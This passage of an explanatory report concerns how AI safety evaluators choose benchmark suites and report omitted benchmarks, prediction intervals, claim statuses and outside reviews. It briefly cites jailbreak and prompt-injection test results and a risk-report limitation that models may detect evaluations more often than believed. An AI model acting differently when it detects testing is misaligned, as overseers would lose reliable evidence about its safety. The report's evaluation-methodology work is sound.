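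Predicting results for newer models is also difficult. On models released after January 2025, Smola's recommended method had an R² of 0.635 when measured against the older models' average, but much of this success came from newer models scoring higher on most things. Measured against the newer models' own average, R² fell to −0.96, so the squared errors were nearly twice as large as those from guessing that average every time. The predictions captured some of the general rise in scores but did not distinguish between the new models. Hardy and colleagues found the reverse with agent benchmarks, where rankings were more reliable than absolute scores. A team therefore has to check separately how well a method predicts rankings and how well it predicts absolute scores.

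Developers can also weaken a link between benchmarks by training towards the tested ones. Keeping some benchmarks private may help, because developers then do not know exactly what those benchmarks measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this by simulating a market with six developers, their users, funders, a regulator and 13 benchmarks. Each model has six abilities, including safety, and its score on each benchmark is a weighted average of them plus noise. Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

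A simplified example suggests that keeping a benchmark private helps only if it measures roughly the right things, and can otherwise make matters worse. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for safety, and its users care about both equally, so their satisfaction is 0.70. On a public benchmark that gives coding 80 percent of the weight, the model's score is 0.82. On a private one that gives coding 90 percent, the score is 0.86, which is further from the users' satisfaction. On a private one that gives coding 60 percent, it is 0.74, which is closer.

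Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Its rules partly determine the gap between scores and satisfaction, so the simulation is not evidence about how real developers respond to private benchmarks.

### What a small trial of an omitted benchmark can add

If an omitted benchmark already exists, the team may be able to run a few of its items instead of predicting the result entirely from other benchmarks. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested a very simple method for doing this. After n outcomes on a new benchmark, of which s are positive, the predicted rate is

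(2m + s) / (2 + n).

The starting estimate m is an average of results on other benchmarks, and the method gives it the weight of two observations. After 31 outcomes, m has 2/33, or about 6 percent, of the total weight.

Ergun and colleagues tested the method on 79 combinations of an AI system and a benchmark. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. With no outcomes from the new benchmark, the method scored 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent, even though it drew on millions of responses to other benchmarks. With 31 outcomes, the score fell to 0.174. Most of the remaining error probably reflects differences between individual items, because estimating a rate from 31 independent outcomes adds less than 0.01 to the expected score.

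Giving more weight to the other benchmarks made the predictions worse. When the researchers gave the starting estimate the weight of 32 observations, the score after 31 outcomes was 0.192. This counts against predicting a system's result on a new benchmark by simply averaging its past results, but it does not rule out better uses of the same data. For 46 of the 79 combinations, the method had too few results for the model and used a general average instead. It also did not account for how hard the new benchmark was or which earlier benchmarks resembled it. A trait model that used other systems' results on the new benchmark might do much better.

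A small trial can settle some disagreements about an omitted benchmark. The two analysts from the earlier example are advising a company that will release its model only if there is less than a 10 percent chance that the unsafe rate exceeds 10 percent. The first analyst initially treats every rate as equally likely, while the second expects a rate of 4 percent. Both then see the model's responses to 31 randomly chosen items.

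| Unsafe responses | First analyst's chance of a rate above 10% | Second analyst's chance | Who would advise release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 90% | 8% | Second only |
| 0 of 31 | 3% | 0.3% | Both |
| 1 of 31 | 16% | 2% | Second only |
| 2 of 31 | 37% | 8% | Second only |
| 3 of 31 | 60% | 19% | Neither |

If the model's true rate of unsafe responses is 4 percent, the trial has about a 28 percent chance of producing none, in which case both analysts will recommend release. It has about a 59 percent chance of producing one or two, in which case they will still disagree. If the true rate is 30 percent, the trial will almost certainly produce at least three, and neither will recommend release. A 31-item trial is therefore much better at detecting a very high rate than at confirming an acceptable one.

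Even so, a few direct observations can be more informative than many indirect ones. In the running example, 2,500 responses on five other benchmarks gave a prediction interval for the sixth that reached about 20 percent. If the first analyst, who uses none of those responses, saw no failures in 31 responses on the sixth benchmark, the 95 percent interval would reach only about 11 percent.

The trial has to use a random sample of the benchmark's items and its normal scorer, or it will measure something else. Like any small test, it also reveals little about rare harms.

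## How evaluation teams can report and justify their choice of benchmarks

Few omitted benchmarks will get even a 31-item trial. To judge whether the other omissions matter, readers of a safety report need the evaluation team to tell them what it left out and why. The team usually knows this when it chooses its suite, but the reasons are hard to reconstruct later.

### What the report should contain

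A report should first state the question and the universe of generalization, meaning the range of conditions its conclusions are meant to cover. The question should be precise enough for a critic to name a relevant benchmark that the team ignored, such as "How often does the model give an unsafe reply to a single harmful request in English?" "Is the model safe?" is too vague for anyone to tell which benchmarks are missing.

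The team should then list the candidate benchmarks, its rule for choosing among them, and the date it fixed the rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* recommends reporting every protocol the evaluators considered, their reasons for choosing each benchmark and scorer, and how the result changes under other scoring methods. Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact version of the model, the date the team accessed it, and the random seeds. With these details, another team can run an omitted benchmark under the same settings, which is the most direct way to settle an argument about it.

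Evaluation teams should give a reason for each benchmark they leave out and, where possible, say whether the omission is likely to make the model look safer or less safe. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to list the risks they exclude, which only 34 percent do, and to state their assumptions about how people will use the model. The direction of the effect is harder to give, but it often follows from the reason. For example, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* uses InjecAgent only in its enhanced attack setting, because attacks in the basic setting almost never worked on most models and so could not be used to rank them. That choice depended on results, and it makes the models look less safe than the basic setting would. Because the paper discloses the choice, readers can allow for it.

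Sometimes readers can even calculate the largest possible effect. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models on 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The unsafe rate rose from 11.1 to 18.7 percent. They had implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because of a limitation in their automated scorer. If the attacks count equally and the missing one had an unsafe rate of x, the rate for all twelve would be

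(11 × 18.65% + x) / 12 = 17.1% + x/12,

or between 17.1 and 25.4 percent. Even if the missing attack had never worked, the jailbreaks would still have raised the unsafe rate. Maple and colleagues also list much larger omissions, including conversations of several turns, images and agents that use tools. No similar calculation is possible for these, because nobody knows what share of real attacks they represent.

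For some omitted benchmarks, usage data can set an upper limit on how often a model would fail in practice. Yu and colleagues estimate this rate by multiplying the share of a given type of request that a model fails to refuse by how common that type is. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of such requests on a benchmark, which implies about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries. A team that had not run the benchmark could still report an upper limit of 50 per 100,000, because that is how often the requests occur. This limit assumes that the model's users resemble WildChat's, and it does not measure the severity of each failure.

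The report should next give the conditional result, in words that don't imply more than the team measured. Yu and colleagues prefer "observed frequency" to "probability" for this reason. If the team adds a wider interval to account for omitted benchmarks, it should state the assumptions behind that interval alongside it. The team should also state in advance what would change its conclusion.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* proposes eight things that every new agent benchmark should report, including how much authority the agent has, how often it refuses harmless tasks, how severe the harms are and how much scores vary between runs. Of the 45 benchmarks and related works in its survey, 26 lack even a basic detail such as the number of tasks or tools. The list would help a team judge whether two benchmarks are similar enough to treat as exchangeable.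 It is meant for people who build benchmarks, so it does not cover how to choose a suite.

### Giving each claim a status

A report that mixes measured and unmeasured claims can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each claim one of four statuses. A claim is supported if adequate evidence backs it for a stated population, version and period; refuted if evidence shows a violation; unresolved if crucial evidence is missing or too weak; and not applicable if the team can justify leaving it aside. For a claim about a rate, the team must set the highest tolerable rate before testing, and the claim is supported only if the upper confidence bound is no higher than that rate.

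Suppose the team in the running example set a limit of 5 percent for the average and 10 percent for any single benchmark. With one-sided 95 percent bounds, its claims would have these statuses:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The average over the five benchmarks is at most 5% | Upper bound about 4.6% | Supported |
| None of the five has an unsafe rate above 10% | Fourth benchmark at 9%, upper bound about 11% | Unresolved |
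| None of the five has an unsafe rate above 5% | Fourth benchmark's lower bound about 7% | Refuted |
| An omitted benchmark has an unsafe rate of at most 10% | No responses | Unresolved |
| The model resists harmful instructions hidden in images | The model accepts only text | Not applicable |

The second row is unresolved even though the team ran all five benchmarks. If the rate stayed at 9 percent, the team would need about 2,200 items on the fourth benchmark to bring the upper bound down to 10 percent. The fourth row is unresolved for a different reason, and more items on the five benchmarks would not resolve it.

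Srivastava insists that an unresolved claim does not mean a system is safe. Under the framework's rules, a company may not fully deploy a system while a claim tied to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It may release the system with restrictions, but only if a tested safeguard outside the model prevents the harm from reaching people. Limiting the number of users is not enough, so the rules would forbid releasing the model to a tenth of its users as a compromise.

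A team could get round this by drawing up its claims from the benchmarks it ran. Every claim might then be supported, because the team would have left out any claims it had not tested. Srivastava's framework makes this harder by requiring the team to draw up a register of possible harms separately from its tests. The register covers twelve categories, from physical safety to privacy. Srivastava also acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system, and that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

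The framework also specifies when evidence is no longer valid. The team lists the components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, its instructions and its tools. If evidence depends critically on the model, a small patch triggers a review, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence. A claim that loses its evidence becomes unresolved again. These settings are illustrative, but they give a team a way to specify what would change its conclusion.

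### Removing benchmarks and recomputing the result

The easiest way to check the choice of a suite is to recompute the average with each benchmark left out in turn. In the running example, the average unsafe rate is 4 percent with all five benchmarks, 2.75 percent without the fourth, and at most 4.5 percent when any other benchmark is left out. The average stays below the 5 percent limit whichever benchmark the team removes, but it depends heavily on the fourth. If the fourth is the only test of its hazard, a reader has good reason to ask for another test of that hazard.

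The check uses only results the team already has, so it can show that a conclusion depends on one benchmark but not what a new kind of benchmark would reveal. It is also of little use for a hazard that has only one test in the suite. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* recommends at least two benchmarks for claims about illegal activity, malware and financial advice, where results depended slightly more on the benchmark than on the type of harm.

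The team can also calculate how high a sixth rate would have to be for a critic to overturn the conclusion. The five rates add up to 20 percentage points, so a sixth rate of x percent would make the average (20 + x)/6 percent, which exceeds 5 percent if x is above 10. This calculation does not predict the sixth result.

The team can check more thoroughly by recomputing the result for every suite it could reasonably have chosen. The five benchmarks can form 16 suites of three or more, with averages from 2.3 to 5.3 percent. Thirteen averages are below 5 percent, two are exactly 5 percent and one is above it. All 16 come from the same five results, so they are not independent evidence. The team can recompute only the suites for which it has results, and there are about 2.2 billion ways to pick five of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue.

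Someone must also decide which alternatives are reasonable. Qin and Tong faced the same question with scoring methods. They reported answers for a primary group of methods they accepted and for a wider review group that added disputed but plausible ones. Adding methods can widen the range of answers but cannot narrow it. In a comparison of automated machine-learning tools, the winner was the same in both groups, and nine of the ten pairwise comparisons held throughout. On BEIR, a search benchmark, the winner stayed the same across five methods but not across an exploratory set of 25. A team that uses this approach for suites should therefore explain why it stopped adding alternatives where it did.

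Outsiders can repeat such calculations only if the team keeps its records. In an August 2026 census, Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct past conclusions from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection built for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. They could analyse only 14. They identified the first obstacle in 103 of the 110 failures by reviewing the records. The most common obstacles were the lack of a link between the evidence and the published claim (47 cases), missing results needed for a comparison (35), and missing records of the judge's decisions (9). Running the evaluations again would not have solved the problem, because new results cannot show what supported the original claim. The census covers one collection on one date, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

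### Fixing the suite in advance

Registering the suite before testing stops a developer from picking the best of several results. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of meeting the safety limit on any one suite. A developer who tries three suites and reports the best result has about a 66 percent chance of reporting a pass, if the results are independent. Real suites overlap, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

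A useful registration includes the candidates, the inclusion rule, the scorers and the limits, with a date that outsiders can verify. The team also has to explain any later change. Maple and colleagues, for example, disclose that they added two attacks after fixing their set of human-labelled responses, so they had no labelled examples for checking the scorer on those attacks. Qin and Tong fixed a random selection of ten evaluations before analysing them, and reported it separately from the cases they had chosen as instructive. A safety team could likewise report separately any benchmarks it adds after seeing its first results.

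Registration can make an omission easier to interpret, though it doesn't show how the model would do on benchmarks that nobody ran. If the team registered a simple rule, such as running every English benchmark with working code, readers can check whether the team followed it and consider what kinds of benchmarks it tends to exclude.

### Letting an outsider hold back a benchmark

The team can get direct evidence about a benchmark outside its suite by having someone else choose and run it. The team would first publish its universe of generalization and a prediction interval. An outside party would then pick a benchmark from that universe, without telling the team which one, and compare the result with the interval.

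Passing one such test is weak evidence that a method is accurate. A method whose 95 percent intervals contained only 70 percent of new results would still pass 70 percent of the time, so a single pass favours an accurate method by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Ten passes out of ten would favour it by a factor of about 21 if the benchmarks were independent. Few organisations could hold back ten benchmarks for one model, but a group of evaluators could pool such tests across many models.

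The result can support the method and still contradict the conclusion. In the running example, a held-back benchmark with a rate of 12 percent would fall inside the prediction interval of 0.5 to 20 percent but would raise the average above the team's 5 percent limit. The evaluators should therefore publish the result as well as whether it fell inside the interval.

An outsider who picks the benchmark most likely to reveal a problem learns more about the worst case, but less about the average, than one who picks at random. Neither approach covers hazards for which no benchmark exists.

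Some institutions already keep test material secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Maple and colleagues do not disclose which attacks they use, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Secret tests do not show whether a developer's own suite predicts results elsewhere unless someone compares the two sets of results.

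### What companies publish and what the rules require

Companies tend to discuss omissions at the level of whole hazards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an explicit claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, along with sections on limitations and on considerations outside its scope. The limitations include that models may detect evaluations more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk and is not exhaustive. This helps readers see which hazards Anthropic considered, but they would need more detail to understand why it ran one benchmark and not another.

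Outside reviewers can add their own conditions to a safety conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, states at the start that the review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It also discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and that Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This shows readers both the conclusion and how little it might take to change it.

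It helps to judge safety claims one at a time, because a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can hide disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

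NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document for evaluators. It leaves out tests of agents because they raise further questions about reliability and sandboxes, and it refers readers to other guides that cover them. Giving a reason and referring readers elsewhere is a good way to report an omission. But the document also excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of refusal, and the interpretation of results, so it gives a team little help in deciding what results from a suite of refusal benchmarks imply about other benchmarks.

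*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft, lists its aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. NIST invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. Adoption is voluntary, so the guidance cannot require companies to explain which benchmarks they left out. NIST has separately recommended explicit statistical models, but evaluation teams still have to choose which benchmarks to include in them.

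A law can require evaluation without specifying how developers should justify their choice of benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* discusses California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. The paper argues that such frameworks often do not specify what makes an evaluation valid for a particular claim, so developers can choose the prompts, scorers, thresholds and form of reporting. If that is right, a developer could meet a general duty to evaluate its model without explaining why it omitted a relevant benchmark. The paper suggests that standards bodies set minimum requirements for evidence, such as calibrated judges, versioned protocols and claims limited to what the test measures. A list of the benchmarks considered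 and omitted would be a natural addition to these requirements.

### A model statement

The team in the running example might publish the following. The details of its candidates are invented.

> This evaluation measured how often the model gives an unsafe reply to a single harmful request in English. The result is meant to extend to other benchmarks that test the same thing, but not to long conversations, other languages or agents that use tools. The team considered nine benchmarks. On 2 March, before running the model on any of them, it decided to include every benchmark with working code and an automatic scorer, except near-duplicates, and set a limit of 5 percent for the average unsafe rate. Five benchmarks qualified. Two had broken code, and the team does not know how the model would do on them. One shares most of its prompts with the first benchmark and would probably give a similar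 result. One needs human scorers, and an earlier version of the model did worse on it than on the five included, so the current model's unsafe rate there is probably above the average reported here. The unsafe rates on the five benchmarks were 2, 4, 3, 9 and 2 percent. The average was 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 4.8 percent that applies only to these five. Without the fourth benchmark, the average would be 2.75 percent. For another benchmark of the same kind, the 95 percent prediction interval is about 0.5 to 20 percent. This assumes that the log-odds of unsafe rates follow a normal distribution and that nothing known in advance makes the new benchmark more or less likely to give a bad result, so it does not apply to the benchmark that needs human scorers. The team cannot yet say whether the model's unsafe rate on an omitted benchmark is below 10 percent. The conclusion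 expires on 2 September, and the team will reconsider it sooner if anyone finds an unsafe rate above 10 percent on a benchmark of this kind, or if the model, its instructions or a scorer changes.

The statement is short enough for a summary page, and a critic can challenge almost every part of it by, for example, repairing the broken code, paying for the human scorers, or arguing that the near-duplicate is less similar than the team believes. The statement leaves out the wider bounds of 3.2 to 23.2 percent on the overall unsafe rate because they require an estimate of how much real use the suite represents, and this team does not have one.

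### Whether to publish the wide interval

Some evaluators would end that statement after its third paragraph. The 0.5 to 20 percent interval depends on assumptions that can't be checked with only five results. A journalist could report that the model is "up to 20 percent unsafe", and the developer could present the interval as proof that it had dealt with omitted benchmarks. With so few results, many models would get similarly wide intervals, which would do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

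Leaving out the prediction interval can also mislead readers, who may take 3.2 to 4.8 percent as a forecast for other benchmarks if they see only that range. A warning that the result covers only the suite should prevent this, but it doesn't indicate how much the result might differ on another benchmark. The prediction interval does, and other teams can test it.

Yu and colleagues suggest a different approach, borrowed from engineering. They would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use and add a safety margin. A threefold margin would turn the average of 4 percent into 12 percent. This is easy to explain, but evaluators would have to justify the size of the margin, and a benchmark rate isn't always a lower bound. Benchmarks contain many more harmful requests than ordinary use does, so Claude 3 Haiku's 2.2 percent failure rate on self-harm requests is far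 higher than the 1 in 100,000 that Yu and colleagues' formula gives for ordinary queries.

Whether a team reports an interval or "unresolved" should depend on the omitted benchmark. If the benchmark belongs to a universe the team has defined, and nothing suggests it is unusual, the team should publish the interval below the conditional result and state the assumptions. If it tests a different hazard, or the team expects a worse result on it, the interval has no sound basis and "unresolved" is more accurate. The report's layout could follow the two groups that Qin and Tong use, with the main result first and the more debatable one clearly separate from it.

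### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

A small team may not have time for all of this. Yu and colleagues concede that some of their recommendations take a lot of effort, and that uneven resources could widen existing inequalities among researchers. But most of the model statement consists of facts the team already has, and the team doesn't have to explain every omission separately. It can cover 150 benchmarks in other languages in one sentence. Once the results exist, repeating the analysis with one benchmark left out at a time takes minutes. Running more benchmarks and hiring outsiders are the expensive steps, and they make most sense where a wrong conclusion could do serious harm. Under Srivastava's rule, a change affects only the evidence that depends on it, so a team doesn't have to repeat every test after each update.

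Confidentiality is a harder problem because a developer may not want to reveal a test for weapons knowledge, or evidence that would help its competitors. It can still report that it left something out. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Maple and colleagues likewise describe their attacks by category and keep the details for authorised reviewers.

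Readers can learn from such descriptions that evidence is missing, but not whether it would change their minds. METR notes that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Giving outside reviewers access to omitted evidence is therefore more useful than publishing a longer list of redactions, provided the reviewers are free to publish their conclusions.

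Developers could also game the report. They could fill the list of candidates with easy benchmarks, define the universe so narrowly that every unfavourable test falls outside it, or give "cost" as the reason for each omission. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* recommends that researchers agree on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks. This would make models easier to compare and stop developers from choosing the tests that suit them, but it would also give every developer the same tests to train towards.

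An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by choosing some of the benchmarks and changing them regularly. Even if the benchmarks are secret, a developer who receives detailed scores after each attempt can gradually adjust its model to them. The evaluator can slow this by reporting only a pass or a fail, or by retiring each benchmark after a few uses. Publishing the retired benchmark's items would let other teams check the scoring and run the benchmark on models not previously tested on it.
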